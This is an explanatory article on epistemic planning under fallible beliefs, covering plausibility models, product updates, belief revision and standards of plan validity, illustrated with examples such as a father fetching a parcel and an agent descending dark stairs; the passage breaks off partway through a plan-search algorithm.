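# Epistemic planning with plausible but uncertain beliefs, and how belief revision affects which plans are valid

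## Background: planning when beliefs may be wrong

Epistemic planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that computes courses of action for reaching a goal. It deals with agents (people, robots or programs) that have only partial information about their situation, and with goals that may concern what someone knows or believes. Much of the early work assumed that an agent's information was incomplete but correct. In practice, agents often rely on beliefs that are likely but not certain, and a plan based on such a belief can fail because the belief is false. The agent may also discover the error partway through the plan and find that the remaining steps no longer make sense. Which plans it should accept therefore depends on how plausible it finds each possibility and how it revises its beliefs when it learns something unexpected.

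### Planning with full and with partial information

A classical planning problem has three parts: an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The usual notation goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson presented in 1971. A state is a list of the facts that hold. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which add facts to the list or remove them. A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem if each action's precondition holds when the agent reaches that action and the goal holds at the end.

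*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) uses the example of a father who wants his daughter's birthday present at home and wrapped. The present is at the post office. He can travel between the two places, pick up a parcel that is where he is, and wrap a present that he is holding. His plan is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it. We can check this plan by updating the list of facts after each action. The check is conclusive because classical planning assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nobody else changes anything.

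Now suppose that there are two post offices and the father does not know which one has the parcel. He has to consider two states instead of one, and the old plan fails at its second step because the precondition for picking up the parcel at the first office is false in one of the states. Bolander replaces this action with an attempt, in which the father gets the parcel if it is there and nothing happens otherwise. A six-step plan then works in both states: go to the first office, try to pick up the parcel, go to the second office, try again, go home, and wrap the parcel.

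Two of those steps are a waste of time if the first attempt succeeds, so the father would do better with a plan that branches. Each branch must depend on something he will know when he reaches it. He can follow "Try the first office, and if you then have the parcel, go home", because trying the office tells him whether the condition holds. He can't follow "If the parcel is at the first office, go there, otherwise go to the second", because he has no way to check the condition before he leaves home. Planners therefore distinguish uncertainty that lasts only while the agent is planning from uncertainty that will remain when it acts. They also have to track the agent's information separately from the facts. If the father fails to get the parcel at the first office and goes home, he is physically back where he started, but he now knows where the parcel is.

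The branching plan is a strong plan, one that reaches the goal under every outcome the agent considers possible. Trying only the first office is a weak plan, which reaches the goal under at least one possible outcome. The father could also telephone the first office before setting out. The call would only give him information, but an epistemic planner treats it as an action like any other. Some actions leave the agent knowing less. Jensen (2014), in *Epistemic and Doxastic Planning*, describes an agent who can see two coins and then shuffles each under a dice cup. She now considers four arrangements possible, and she has to lift both cups to find out which is the real one.

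### Knowledge, belief and beliefs open to correction

The states the father has to consider are possible worlds, which are complete ways the situation could be, as far as he can tell. Jaakko Hintikka published the first book on the logic of knowledge in 1962. In this logic, an agent knows a statement when it is true in every world that is possible for that agent. The father therefore knows that he is at home and that one of the two offices has the parcel, but not which one. Someone who can see the parcel on a shelf in the second office knows more, but that doesn't help the father. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) describes planning problems from the agent's own point of view as well as from that of an all-seeing observer, because the agent has to choose with the information it has.

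Logicians write K for "the agent knows that" and B for "the agent believes that". *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning Foundations and Challenges* (Burigana, 2024) explains that whatever an agent knows is true, whereas its beliefs need only be consistent. In terms of possible worlds, an agent's beliefs can exclude the actual world, which its knowledge never does.

A true belief may not be knowledge. In Burigana's example, John looks into a field and sees what looks exactly like a sheep. The animal is a dog in disguise, but a real sheep happens to be standing behind the hill. John's belief that there is a sheep in the field is true, and he has a good reason for it, but that reason has nothing to do with why it is true. From where he stands, he cannot tell this belief from an ordinary well-founded one, and a planner cannot tell the two apart among its own beliefs either.

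Some papers treat "knowledge" and "belief" as interchangeable, and *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) does so explicitly. This is harmless as long as nothing contradicts what the agent believes. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) describe an agent that has ruled out every world in which a certain statement is true, and then comes to accept that statement. If the agent simply discards every world that conflicts with the statement, no worlds remain, and it believes everything, including contradictions. This makes planning useless, because with no worlds left in which a plan could fail, every plan trivially counts as reaching the goal.

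The agent needs beliefs that it can give up. A belief is defeasible if the agent holds it because it is the most plausible view and would give it up on learning otherwise. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives a standard example. A database contains four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. Then the bird turns out to be black. At least one of the four statements must be given up, and logic alone does not determine which. Most people would give up the generalisation about swans before the geography, which means that they already rank their beliefs by how willing they are to give them up.

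The father's case shows the same thing if we add a delivery notice that names the first office. Such notices are usually right, so he believes the parcel is there, but he has seen wrong ones and does not rule out the second office. He *knows* only that the parcel is at one of the two. If the clerk at the first office has no parcel for him, he drops his belief and concludes that it is at the second. A plausibility ordering makes this fallback explicit by ranking the possible worlds according to how plausible the agent finds them.

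### Valid plans and successful plans

When beliefs can be false, a plan's validity is separate from its success. A plan is *valid* if, according to the agent's knowledge and beliefs, it reaches the goal to the required standard. It is *successful* if it reaches the goal in the actual world, whatever the agent believes. If the father's standard is that a plan must work in the worlds he finds most plausible, and he visits only one office, his plan can be valid and successful, valid but unsuccessful, successful but invalid, or neither.

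| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid and successful | The father goes to the first office, as the notice directs. The parcel is there. |
| Valid but failing | He goes to the first office, as the notice directs. The notice was wrong, and he comes home with nothing. |
| Invalid but lucky | He goes to the second office because it is closer, though he believes the parcel is at the first. The notice was wrong, and he gets the parcel. |
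| Neither valid nor successful | He goes to the second office because it is closer, though he believes the parcel is at the first. The notice was right, and he comes home with nothing. |

The outcome of a plan therefore doesn't prove whether the father chose well. Even a valid plan may succeed by coincidence. For example, if John goes into the field to fetch a sheep, he may well return with one.

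Whether a plan is valid also depends on the standard it must meet. If the birthday is tomorrow and the father insists on a plan that works in every world he considers possible, a trip to the first office alone is no longer valid, and he must be prepared to go on to the second. Such a strong plan cannot fail as long as what he takes for knowledge really is knowledge and his actions work as he thinks they do, because the actual world is then among those the plan covers. A plan that covers only the most plausible worlds may fail even under these conditions.

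When the clerk shakes her head, a plan that goes straight to the second office becomes valid. It was invalid a minute earlier, and only the father's beliefs have changed since then. If he had instead concluded that the clerk had not looked properly, a different plan would be valid. So how an agent revises its beliefs helps determine which plans it should accept.

A planning account can separate truth from belief without including belief revision. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) describes what is true at the start separately from what the agent believes, as validity and success require. In its basic account, however, observation can only make the agent more certain, and the agent is right about how actions work. An agent with a false belief about what its actions do can fail even if it is right about the starting situation.

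### Beliefs about other agents

If the present is to be a surprise, the father wants it at home and wrapped, and he also wants his daughter not to know that he has it. If she is at home, he could physically wrap it there, but she would find out about it, so in Bolander's treatment of the case the only plan left is to wrap it at the post office.

A belief about what another agent knows or believes is a nested belief. Herzig (2020), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Epistemic Planning*, lists ways such attitudes enter a planning problem: an agent may not know whether another agent knows something, may want to find out whether they know it, or may want them to know it. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, mention a plan with deeper nesting, whose goal is for Alice to believe that Bob believes that she did not eat his chocolate cake.

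Other agents can also be wrong, and a planner may have to reckon with their errors. Psychologists test for this ability with a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look when she returns? The right answer is the basket, because Sally will act on her false belief. Jensen reports the results that Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues obtained from 61 children in 1985. Some 85% of the clinically normal children and 86% of those with Down's syndrome answered correctly, while 80% of the autistic children did not. Every child could say where the marble really was, so the difficulty lay in Sally's belief and not in the facts. (Later critics have questioned how much such tasks reveal about a person's general grasp of other minds.)

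Bolander and Andersen put a version of this story into their planning framework. In their version everyone knows that Anne might move the marble while Sally is out, so Sally ends up unsure where it is rather than mistaken. For simplicity, their models represent knowledge, which cannot be false. Bolander's later introduction includes a case of false belief. The father telephones the first post office, and the employee at the second office does not notice or even consider that a call might have taken place. She goes on believing that the father has no idea where the parcel is. To represent her, the model has to let an agent leave the actual world out of those she considers possible.

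### Where the field came from

Planners that reason about their own knowledge came before the general theory. In 2002 Ron Petrick and Fahiem Bacchus presented PKS (Planning with Knowledge and Sensing), which stores what a single agent knows in four databases and treats actions as changes to them. According to Jensen, PKS could solve the planning problems of its day, but it cannot represent every state of information, so it misses some plans that exist.

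The general theory came from dynamic epistemic logic, the study of how events change what agents know. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki published a form of this logic built mainly on the event model, which describes an action as a set of possible events, each with a precondition, and records which events each agent can tell apart. Later versions also let events change the facts. Applying an action pairs every possible world with every event that can happen in it, and each pair becomes a new world. An agent can tell two new worlds apart if it could tell apart either the original worlds or the events.

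In 2011 Bolander and Andersen, and independently Benedikt Löwe, Eric Pacuit and Andreas Witzel, used this framework to build a theory of planning. The initial state is a model of the agents' knowledge, the actions are event models, and the goal is a statement that can mention knowledge. With a single agent, a procedure can always determine whether a plan exists, because a finite set of basic facts allows only finitely many states of information. With several agents, knowledge about knowledge can be nested without limit, and Bolander and Andersen proved that no procedure can answer this question for every problem. Planning and dynamic logic were still fairly separate fields when the 2014 Dagstuhl research seminar *Planning with epistemic goals* brought them together. A second Dagstuhl seminar followed in 2017.

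Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors the link between belief change and conditional sentences. In 1985 they published a joint paper setting out general conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. This "AGM" model, named after their initials, and the work that grew out of it still form the core of research on belief revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. The model distinguishes adding a belief (expansion), removing one (contraction), and adding one while removing whatever conflicts with it (revision). Programmers had been building systems that retract conclusions since the 1970s. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, argue that the two lines of work have never been fully integrated. They say the early programs ran but had no systematic theory behind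 them, and exact AGM revision takes too much computation to use on a large scale.

AGM revision concerns one agent's beliefs about the facts. Epistemic planners usually store the beliefs of all agents, including beliefs about beliefs, in a single model of possible worlds. In 2014, Jensen's thesis brought beliefs ranked by plausibility into single-agent planning. For several agents, Thielscher and Son write in 2026 that planning is well understood when the agents merely lack knowledge, but that there is no established theory of how to change the model of possible worlds when an action reveals that an agent's belief was false.

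## How a plausibility model represents beliefs and actions

A planner that works with fallible beliefs has to keep track of how the agent ranks the possible worlds, as well as which worlds there are. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets introduced plausibility models for this purpose in 2006. Andersen, Bolander and Jensen (2013), in *Don’t Plan for the Unexpected*, adapted them to planning by a single agent. In their version a plausibility model has four parts:

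- **W**, a set of possible worlds.
- **∼**, the indistinguishability relation. If w ∼ v, the agent cannot tell w from v. The relation divides W into separate groups, the information cells.
- **≤**, the plausibility ordering. If w ≤ v, the agent finds w at least as plausible as v, so the *smallest* worlds are the most plausible.
- **V**, the valuation, which lists the worlds in which each basic fact holds.

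We write w < v if w is strictly more plausible than v, and w ≃ v if the two are equally plausible. The ordering must be reflexive and transitive, and every non-empty set of worlds must have at least one most plausible member. It follows that the agent can compare any two worlds. It also follows that as long as any worlds remain, some of them are on top. (Some authors turn the ordering round and put the most plausible worlds at the high end.)

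A model of the father with the delivery notice needs two worlds: w₁, where the parcel is at the first office, and w₂, where it is at the second. He cannot tell them apart, so w₁ ∼ w₂, but he trusts the notice, so w₁ is more plausible, written w₁ < w₂. The strict ranking means that he is ready to act on his belief. If he had only a faint hunch about the first office, Bolander and Grosinger (*Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*) would rank the two worlds equally, and he would have no belief about which office has the parcel.

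Three definitions connect the model to what the agent knows and believes at a world w:

- **Kφ** (the agent knows φ) holds if φ is true in every world of w's information cell.
- **Bφ** (the agent believes φ) holds if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds of that cell.
- **B^ψ φ** (conditional on ψ, the agent believes φ) holds if φ is true in all the most plausible ψ-worlds of that cell, meaning the worlds where ψ is true.

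The ordering is the same throughout a cell, so the agent always knows what it believes. *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (Demey, 2011) starts from a more general definition, in which each world has its own ordering and an agent can be unsure of its own beliefs.

### Conditional belief

Suppose we split the first world in two, so that the parcel may be on the shelf at the first office (a), at the second office (b), or in the back room of the first office (c). The father ranks these worlds a < b < c, from most to least plausible. He believes that the parcel is at the first office but, conditional on its not being on the shelf, he believes that it is at the second. If he sees an empty shelf, he removes a, b becomes the most plausible world, and he sets off for the second office. The ordering determines how he revises his belief, so he needs no separate rule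 for that.

Another father might rank the worlds a < c < b. His plain beliefs are the same, but when he sees the empty shelf, he asks the clerk to check the back room. Plain beliefs therefore don't determine conditional beliefs, and van Benthem and Smets (2015) note in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* that conditional belief cannot be defined in terms of plain belief.

Suppose the parcel is in the back room. The first father began with a true belief about which office had it, then learned something true and ended up with a false belief. Van Benthem and Smets use a model with the same structure to show that true information can mislead. They call a belief *safe* if it holds in the actual world and in every world of the cell that is at least as plausible. No true information about the facts can overturn a safe belief. The first father's belief was true but not safe, because b was more plausible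 than the actual world.

A law of the logic states the link between conditional belief and revision exactly. Let [!ψ] mean "after the agent learns ψ as hard information". For any φ about plain facts,

[!ψ]Bφ ↔ (ψ → B^ψ φ).

Under this law, the agent believes φ after learning ψ exactly when, if ψ is true, it already believed φ conditional on ψ. The law needs a correction when φ is about beliefs. Suppose someone truthfully tells the father, "The parcel is at the second office and you don't believe it." Once he accepts this, he believes the parcel is there, so the second half of the sentence becomes false. His earlier conditional belief was about the situation *before* the news. The general law, which Demey also gives, therefore has [!ψ]φ in place of φ on the right-hand side.

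Plans usually have several steps, so an agent may have to revise its beliefs more than once. Classical (AGM) belief revision theory describes only the agent's new plain beliefs, not how to revise them after the next surprise. In 2006, Baltag and Smets gave a complete logic of conditional beliefs in *Conditional Doxastic Models* and showed that their models match a version of AGM theory. Van Benthem and, separately, Baltag and Smets then worked out how the conditional beliefs themselves change, so that each revision leaves the agent with a full plausibility ordering to use in the next one.

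### Actions and the product update

The event model of an action is a finite set of events with its own ∼ and ≤. Each event e has a precondition pre(e) and a postcondition post(e), which specifies the facts it changes. Baltag and Smets added the plausibility ordering to the older event models, and Hans van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi studied event models that change facts. Andersen, Bolander and Jensen combined the two, because most plans have to change the world as well as the agent's view of it.

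One of their examples is an agent who wants to pay for a beer with her debit card. She believes, without being certain, that her account is empty. Call the world with an empty account w₁ and the world with enough money w₂, so that w₁ ∼ w₂ and w₁ < w₂. Three things can happen when she tries to pay:

| Event | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| e₁: the bank declines the card | The account is empty | The payment fails |
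| e₂: the payment goes through | There is money | The payment succeeds |
| e₃: the card reader malfunctions | None | The payment fails |

Card readers mostly work, so e₁ and e₂ are equally plausible and e₃ is less plausible. She will see only whether the payment went through, so she can tell e₂ from the other two events, but not e₁ from e₃.

The product update combines the old model with the event model in four steps.

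1. *Pair worlds with events.* Keep the pair (w, e) if pre(e) is true in w. Of the six pairs here, (w₁, e₂) and (w₂, e₁) drop out. The other four become the new worlds.
2. *Change the facts.* In (w, e), the postcondition of e settles the facts it mentions, and all other facts stay as they were in w. The payment is complete only in (w₂, e₂).
3. *Work out what the agent can tell apart.* (w, e) ∼ (v, f) if w ∼ v and e ∼ f. This gives two information cells. One contains only the successful payment, and the other contains the three failures.
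4. *Rank the new worlds.* (w, e) ≤ (v, f) if e < f, or if e ≃ f and w ≤ v. The result is (w₁, e₁) < (w₂, e₂) < (w₁, e₃) < (w₂, e₃).

The planner can simplify this result by dropping the less plausible of the worlds (w₁, e₁) and (w₁, e₃). They agree on every fact and lie in the same cell, so the agent has no use for the distinction. *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (Andersen, Bolander and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this for several agents: among worlds that satisfy the same formulas in the logic of conditional belief, only the most plausible one matters.

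The first step can mislead a planner by deleting worlds in which an action would fail. Suppose the action "pick up the parcel" has a single event whose precondition is that the parcel is there. Applying it to the father's model at the first office would delete the world in which the parcel is elsewhere, so he would seem certain to get it. Andersen and his co-authors therefore call an action *applicable* only if every world in the model satisfies the precondition of at least one event. An attempt that may fail meets this condition because it also has an event for failure.

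### Why the event's plausibility decides first

The fourth step uses a ranking rule called the action-priority update, which Baltag and Smets set out in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008). The rule compares the plausibility of the events first and uses the old ordering only to break ties.

To see why the events take priority, suppose the father telephones an employee, who says from memory that the parcel is at the second office. Either she is right (event r, with the precondition that the parcel is at the second office) or she is mistaken (event m, with the precondition that it is at the first). The father cannot tell which event is happening, but he trusts her, so r < m. Only the pairs (w₂, r) and (w₁, m) satisfy the preconditions, and the ordering of the events makes (w₂, r) more plausible. He now believes that the parcel is at the second office but still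 considers the first possible. If the old ordering had decided first, w₁ would have remained more plausible. Soft information, such as a trusted report, could then settle questions on which the agent had no opinion but could never correct a belief.

The rule also removes the need for a separate update for each way of revising beliefs. The events r and m have the same effect as a revision policy that ranks every world where the report is true above every world where it is false. A designer who wants another policy can change the events or their ranking and keep the same rule.

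The rule looks doubtful when evidence has built up over time. Suppose ten employees tell the father that the parcel is at the first office, and an eleventh says that it is at the second. If he trusts each speaker when she speaks, the eleventh report reverses his belief. w₁ was already on top after the first report, so the next nine did not change the ordering. Van Benthem and Smets point out that a single signal can outweigh a lifetime of evidence against it. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) takes the extreme case from a film comedy, where a man states a fact, then its opposite, then the fact again, and his listeners believe him every time.

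A designer can avoid this by ranking the eleventh employee's two events equally, so that her report changes nothing. Van Ditmarsch likewise distinguishes hearers who revise their beliefs to fit whatever they hear from sceptical ones who reject whatever contradicts their beliefs. But someone then has to decide how far to trust the eleventh report before applying the update, and the ordering does not record how many earlier reports there were to guide that decision. The rule best suits actions whose likely outcomes do not depend on a long record of evidence, such as tossing a coin.

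### The biased coin

Andersen, Bolander and Jensen imagine a coin that is biased towards heads and lies on a table showing heads. The initial model has a single world. The agent considers what would happen if she tossed the coin in full view. The toss has two events without preconditions, one that makes the coin show heads and one that makes it show tails. The heads event is more plausible because of the bias, and the agent can tell the events apart because she will be watching. The product update gives two worlds, each in its own information cell, with the heads world more plausible than the tails world.

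Next she considers shuffling the coin under a dice cup and leaving the cup on top. The events have the same effects and ranking as before, but now she cannot tell them apart. The update again gives a heads world ranked above a tails world, but now both are in a single cell. If she shuffles the coin, she will believe that it shows heads but will not know it.

Finally, she considers lifting the cup. This action also has two events, seeing heads, whose precondition is that the coin shows heads, and seeing tails, whose precondition is that it shows tails. Neither event changes any facts. Two of the four pairs of worlds and events survive the first step. The events are equally plausible, because lifting a cup favours neither face, so the worlds keep their old ordering, with heads more plausible than tails. She can tell the events apart, so the worlds fall into separate cells. Apart from the names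 of the worlds, the resulting model is the same as the one for the open toss.

| Action she is considering | What she expects now | What she will know or believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing the coin in view | Heads | She will know which face is up |
| Shuffling it under the cup | Heads | She will believe heads without knowing it |
| Shuffling it, then lifting the cup | Heads | She will know which face is up |

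### What the agent expects and what it will find out

The middle column of the table describes the agent's *a priori* view of a future state, which she has before she acts. The last column describes her *a posteriori* view, which she will have when she reaches that state. She compares all the worlds in the model in her a priori view, but only those within one information cell in her a posteriori view. Bolander and Grosinger derive the a posteriori view from the a priori one by keeping the plausibility comparisons between worlds that the agent still won't be able to tell apart and deleting the rest.

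If the open toss comes up tails, she expected heads before the toss and knows afterwards that it is tails. A planner needs her expectation to decide which outcomes to prepare for, and her later knowledge to determine which branches she can follow. She can carry out the plan "if it is heads, pick up the coin" after an open toss, but not while the cup is still in place.

Many plausibility models cannot represent the difference. Baltag and Smets considered an a priori ordering in 2006, but in later work they compared only worlds that the agent cannot tell apart, as do van Benthem and Smets. Comparing only those worlds is enough to describe a present situation. After the open toss, however, the agent can tell heads from tails, so the model would no longer compare them and would lose the fact that the agent expected heads.

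Her expectation is also harder to write as a formula than it looks. In dynamic logic, [toss]φ means that φ holds after *every* possible outcome of the toss, so B[toss]heads means that she believes the coin is certain to land heads, which is false. The weaker condition "some outcome is heads" is too weak, because a coin biased towards tails would also satisfy it.

Baltag and Smets proposed considering only the events that seem most plausible to the agent while the action is happening. This correctly gives heads for the shuffle under the cup. It fails for the open toss because the agent sees which event is happening, and an event alone in its cell is automatically the most plausible one there. Bolander and Grosinger instead choose from all the events the agent compares in advance, which gives heads in both cases. They also introduce a separate expectation operator, which picks out the most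 plausible worlds in the model that results from the action.

Andersen, Bolander and Jensen had solved the problem for a single agent by letting B range over the whole model and adding an operator X, "locally", that restricts attention to one information cell. BX can describe what the agent expects to know and believe later. In the debit-card example, the agent expects to end up knowing that the payment has failed and believing that her account is empty, while still considering it possible that there is money in it.

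When there are several agents, each needs its own plausibility ordering, and some worlds may not be comparable for some agents. If a robot knows that a trick coin will land heads, tails is impossible for the robot, not just unlikely. The tails world must still stay in the model if a human bystander considers it possible. Bolander and Grosinger therefore leave the two worlds unranked for the robot and rank them for the human.

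The agent expects to be in the most plausible information cell, which is the one that contains a most plausible world. That cell can also contain very implausible worlds. For example, the agent at the bar expects the payment to fail, and the cell for a failed payment includes the world in which she has money and the reader malfunctioned. This world is the least plausible of all, even less plausible than the one in which the payment succeeds, but it belongs in the cell because she cannot rule out a malfunction if the payment fails. Whether the rest of her plan must also work in that world depends on how strong a plan she wants.

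## How a plan is judged and found when only some outcomes are expected

An agent stands at the top of an unlit staircase and wants to reach the basement unharmed. She will probably trip if she goes down in the dark, but she will certainly get down safely if the light is on. The light switch is beside her, and she believes the bulb works but is not certain.

Andersen and colleagues use this example to show what is missing from strong and weak planning. The agent has no strong plan, because nothing she can do is guaranteed to work if the bulb is broken. She has several weak plans, but one of them is to walk down in the dark, and weak planning gives her no reason to prefer another. The obvious plan is to flick the switch, expecting the light to come on, and then go down. A planner can single out this plan only if it takes into account which outcomes she expects.

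### Writing a plan and checking it

A planning problem in this framework has an initial state, a finite library of actions and a goal formula φ. The actions are event models. The initial state is a single information cell, which contains every world the agent cannot rule out when she starts. A plan is a small program built from four constructs:

- **E**: perform the action E.
- **skip**: do nothing.
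- **π₁; π₂**: carry out π₁, then π₂.
- **if ψ then π₁ else π₂**: carry out π₁ if the agent knows ψ, and π₂ otherwise.

The last construct tests whether the agent knows ψ, so a plan cannot branch on facts that are hidden from her. She takes the "else" branch both when she knows that ψ is false and when she doesn't know whether it is true. For example, if the coin is covered and her plan is "if the coin shows heads, do nothing, else lift the cup", she lifts the cup.

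To check a plan, we translate it into a formula and evaluate that formula in the initial state. Let ⟦π⟧φ mean that π reaches φ to the required standard. Three of the translation rules are the same for every standard:

- ⟦skip⟧φ = φ
- ⟦π₁; π₂⟧φ = ⟦π₁⟧(⟦π₂⟧φ)
- ⟦if ψ then π₁ else π₂⟧φ = (Kψ → ⟦π₁⟧φ) ∧ (¬Kψ → ⟦π₂⟧φ)

The rule for sequences requires π₁ to lead to a state from which π₂ reaches φ. The standards differ only in the rule for a single action.

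### Four standards

Under every standard, the action must be applicable (written ⟨E⟩⊤), with at least one possible event in each world. It must also satisfy one of these formulas:

| Standard | Formula | Where φ must hold after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | [E]XKφ | Throughout every information cell |
| Weak | K̂⟨E⟩XKφ | Throughout at least one information cell |
| Strong plausibility | [E]BXKφ | Throughout every most plausible cell |
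| Weak plausibility | [E]B̂XKφ | Throughout at least one most plausible cell |

K̂ψ means that ψ is true in at least one world the agent cannot rule out, and B̂ψ means that ψ is true in at least one of the most plausible worlds. [E]ψ means that ψ holds after every outcome of E, and ⟨E⟩ψ means that ψ holds after at least one.

Read from left to right, the strong plausibility formula applies the action ([E]), selects the most plausible worlds in the whole resulting model (B), moves to each world's information cell (X), and requires φ to be true everywhere in that cell (K). B comes after [E] because, as the biased coin example showed, B[E] would also cover outcomes the agent does not expect.

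The four standards form a hierarchy. Every strong plan is a strong plausibility plan, because φ holds in the most plausible cells if it holds in all of them. Every strong plausibility plan is a weak plausibility plan, because an applicable action leaves at least one world and therefore at least one most plausible cell. Every weak plausibility plan is a weak plan, because a most plausible cell is one of the cells.

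None of these implications holds in reverse, as Bolander's example of a trip to a single post office shows. If the father has no delivery notice and finds the two offices equally plausible, success and failure are also equally plausible, so the trip is a weak plausibility plan but not a strong plausibility plan. Once a notice names the first office, he expects to succeed, and the same trip becomes a strong plausibility plan. It would be a strong plan only if he could rule out the second office.

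### The basement

The formal version of the basement example uses five basic facts: whether the agent is at the top of the stairs, whether the light is on, whether the bulb works, whether the switch is on, and whether she is unharmed. At the start there are two worlds, one with a working bulb and one with a broken one. She cannot tell them apart, but finds the first more plausible. Her goal is to be at the bottom and unharmed.

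Flicking the switch has two possible events. If the bulb works and the switch is off, the light comes on. Otherwise she ends up in the dark. She can see which event has happened, so she also learns whether the bulb works.

Going down also has two events. She can always arrive safely, but in the dark she can also trip, which is more plausible. She will notice whether she has hurt herself.

| Plan | Highest standard it meets | Why |
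|---|---|---|
| Go down in the dark | Weak | She may arrive safely, but she expects to trip |
| Flick the switch, then go down | Strong plausibility | She expects the light to come on, and with the light on she cannot trip |
| Flick the switch. If the light stays off, flick it again, replace the bulb and flick it once more. Then go down | Strong | It works with either bulb |

The last plan needs an extra action, replacing the bulb, which hurts her if the switch is on. If the bulb is broken, the first flick turns the switch on but produces no light, so she has to turn it off before touching the bulb.

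She could not save effort by replacing the bulb first. That action has the precondition that the bulb is broken, and she does not know whether it is until she flicks the switch. Replacing the bulb is therefore not applicable at the start, so "replace the bulb, flick the switch, go down" is not valid even as a weak plan.

If there is even a small chance that the new bulb is faulty too, she no longer has a strong plan, because however many replacements a plan includes, all of them could be faulty. Flicking the switch and going down is still a strong plausibility plan. When almost anything can go wrong, a planner that accepts only strong plans will often find none.

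The strong plausibility standard places no conditions on what a plan does after an unexpected outcome, which is a weakness. "Flick the switch, then go down" and "flick the switch, then go down if the light is on" meet it equally well. If the bulb turns out to be broken, the first plan sends her down the dark stairs, while the second leaves her safely at the top. Andersen and colleagues assume that an agent who meets an unexpected outcome will stop and replan. The second plan is much safer for an agent that executes its plan to the end.

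Andersen and colleagues also considered giving each outcome a probability. They preferred a plausibility ordering because the agent would need a source for the probabilities, and because probabilities add unnecessary complexity when she only needs to know which of two plans she can expect to succeed. The ordering does not show how small risks add up over a long plan.

### Ignoring only what the agent would notice

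Every formula in the table of standards ends in XKφ, so the goal must hold throughout an information cell, not just in its most plausible worlds. The agent may therefore ignore an unlikely outcome only if she could tell that it had happened. An outcome she would not notice stays in the same cell as the one she expects, so the plan has to allow for it.

Suppose the biased coin shows tails and the agent wants it to show heads. If she tosses it in full view, heads and tails fall into separate cells and the heads cell is more plausible, so the toss is a strong plausibility plan. If she instead shuffles the coin under a cup, heads is still more plausible, but both worlds are now in one cell. Since heads does not hold throughout that cell and there is no other cell, the shuffle is not even a weak plan, although she believes the coin will land on heads.

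She can make this plan valid by adding a step that doesn't affect the coin. If she shuffles it and then lifts the cup, the two worlds separate, and she again has a strong plausibility plan.

She can also change the goal to only *believing* that the coin shows heads. She is certain to believe this after the shuffle, because there is only one cell and the heads world is the more plausible one in it.

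| Plan | Highest standard if the goal is heads | Highest standard if the goal is to believe heads |
|---|---|---|
| Toss in full view | Strong plausibility | Strong plausibility |
| Shuffle under the cup | None | Strong |
| Shuffle, then lift the cup | Strong plausibility | Strong plausibility |

The right-hand column shows the risk of making a belief the goal. Looking at the coin makes the plan weaker, because the agent might see tails, so a planner that looks for the strongest plan would leave the cup where it is. A belief is a reasonable goal when the agent will never be able to check the fact, but using it as a substitute for the fact favors plans that avoid checking.

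Preconditions work in the same way. Andersen (2015), in *Towards Theory-of-Mind agents using Automated Planning and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describes a shopper at a record fair who has no cash. She plans to go to the cash machine at the other end of the market, come back and pay. There is a small chance that a pickpocket will take the money on the way without her noticing. Paying requires cash, and after the walk back, her information cell includes a world in which she has none. Paying is therefore not applicable, so a plan that most people would call good fails even the weak standard.

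One remedy is to replace "pay" with "try to pay". Andersen describes a general way to do this: add to each action a less plausible event in which it fails, covering the worlds where the action would otherwise be impossible. The shopper will see whether the payment goes through, so failure gets its own cell, and she does not expect it. Withdrawing cash and then trying to pay is a strong plausibility plan. However, if every action has such an event, every action is applicable everywhere, and a planner has many more choices to search. Andersen therefore prefers to plan with the original actions and uses the extended ones afterwards to work out what must have happened.

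In the debit-card example, the expected cell includes a very implausible world in which the agent has money but the card reader malfunctions. As long as she cannot tell that world from the others in the cell, every action she plans must be applicable in it, and if the plan ends before she can tell them apart, the goal must hold in it too. If a later observation would distinguish it as an unexpected outcome, a plausibility plan need not cover it after that observation.

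Andersen describes the benefit of this caution as being "epistemically safe". While planning, the agent sets aside only possibilities that she will be able to recognise if they occur. The actual world therefore never drops out of her model unnoticed, and she discovers a surprise before taking an action that depends on its not having happened. But she has to keep track of every unlikely possibility that she cannot observe. Andersen points out that people don't do this. For example, someone who expects to find their bicycle where they left it does not plan for its theft.

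Andersen therefore sketches a less demanding method, default planning, in which the agent keeps only the outcomes she believes in and drops the others, whether or not she would notice if they occurred. The shopper then ignores the possibility of pickpockets, and "withdraw cash, then pay" is valid again. But if she reaches into an empty pocket at the stall, none of the worlds left in her model fits what she observes. She has to go back over her past actions and observations and readmit less plausible worlds to find an explanation that fits. Default planning therefore needs a method of belief revision, which plausibility planning does not need. Andersen presents default planning as work in progress, with several proofs missing, and expects it to save effort only if the agent's beliefs are usually right.

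### Searching for a plan

Andersen and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds plans of any of the four strengths. It builds a tree with two kinds of node. At an *or-node* the agent chooses an action, and at an *and-node* the environment determines which of the distinguishable outcomes occurs. They compare this to a game in which the agent and the environment take turns. The tree starts as a single or-node that contains the initial state, and it grows by repeating three steps:

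1. Choose an or-node and an applicable action that the algorithm has not yet tried there.
2. Apply the action with the product update and put the resulting model in a new and-node.
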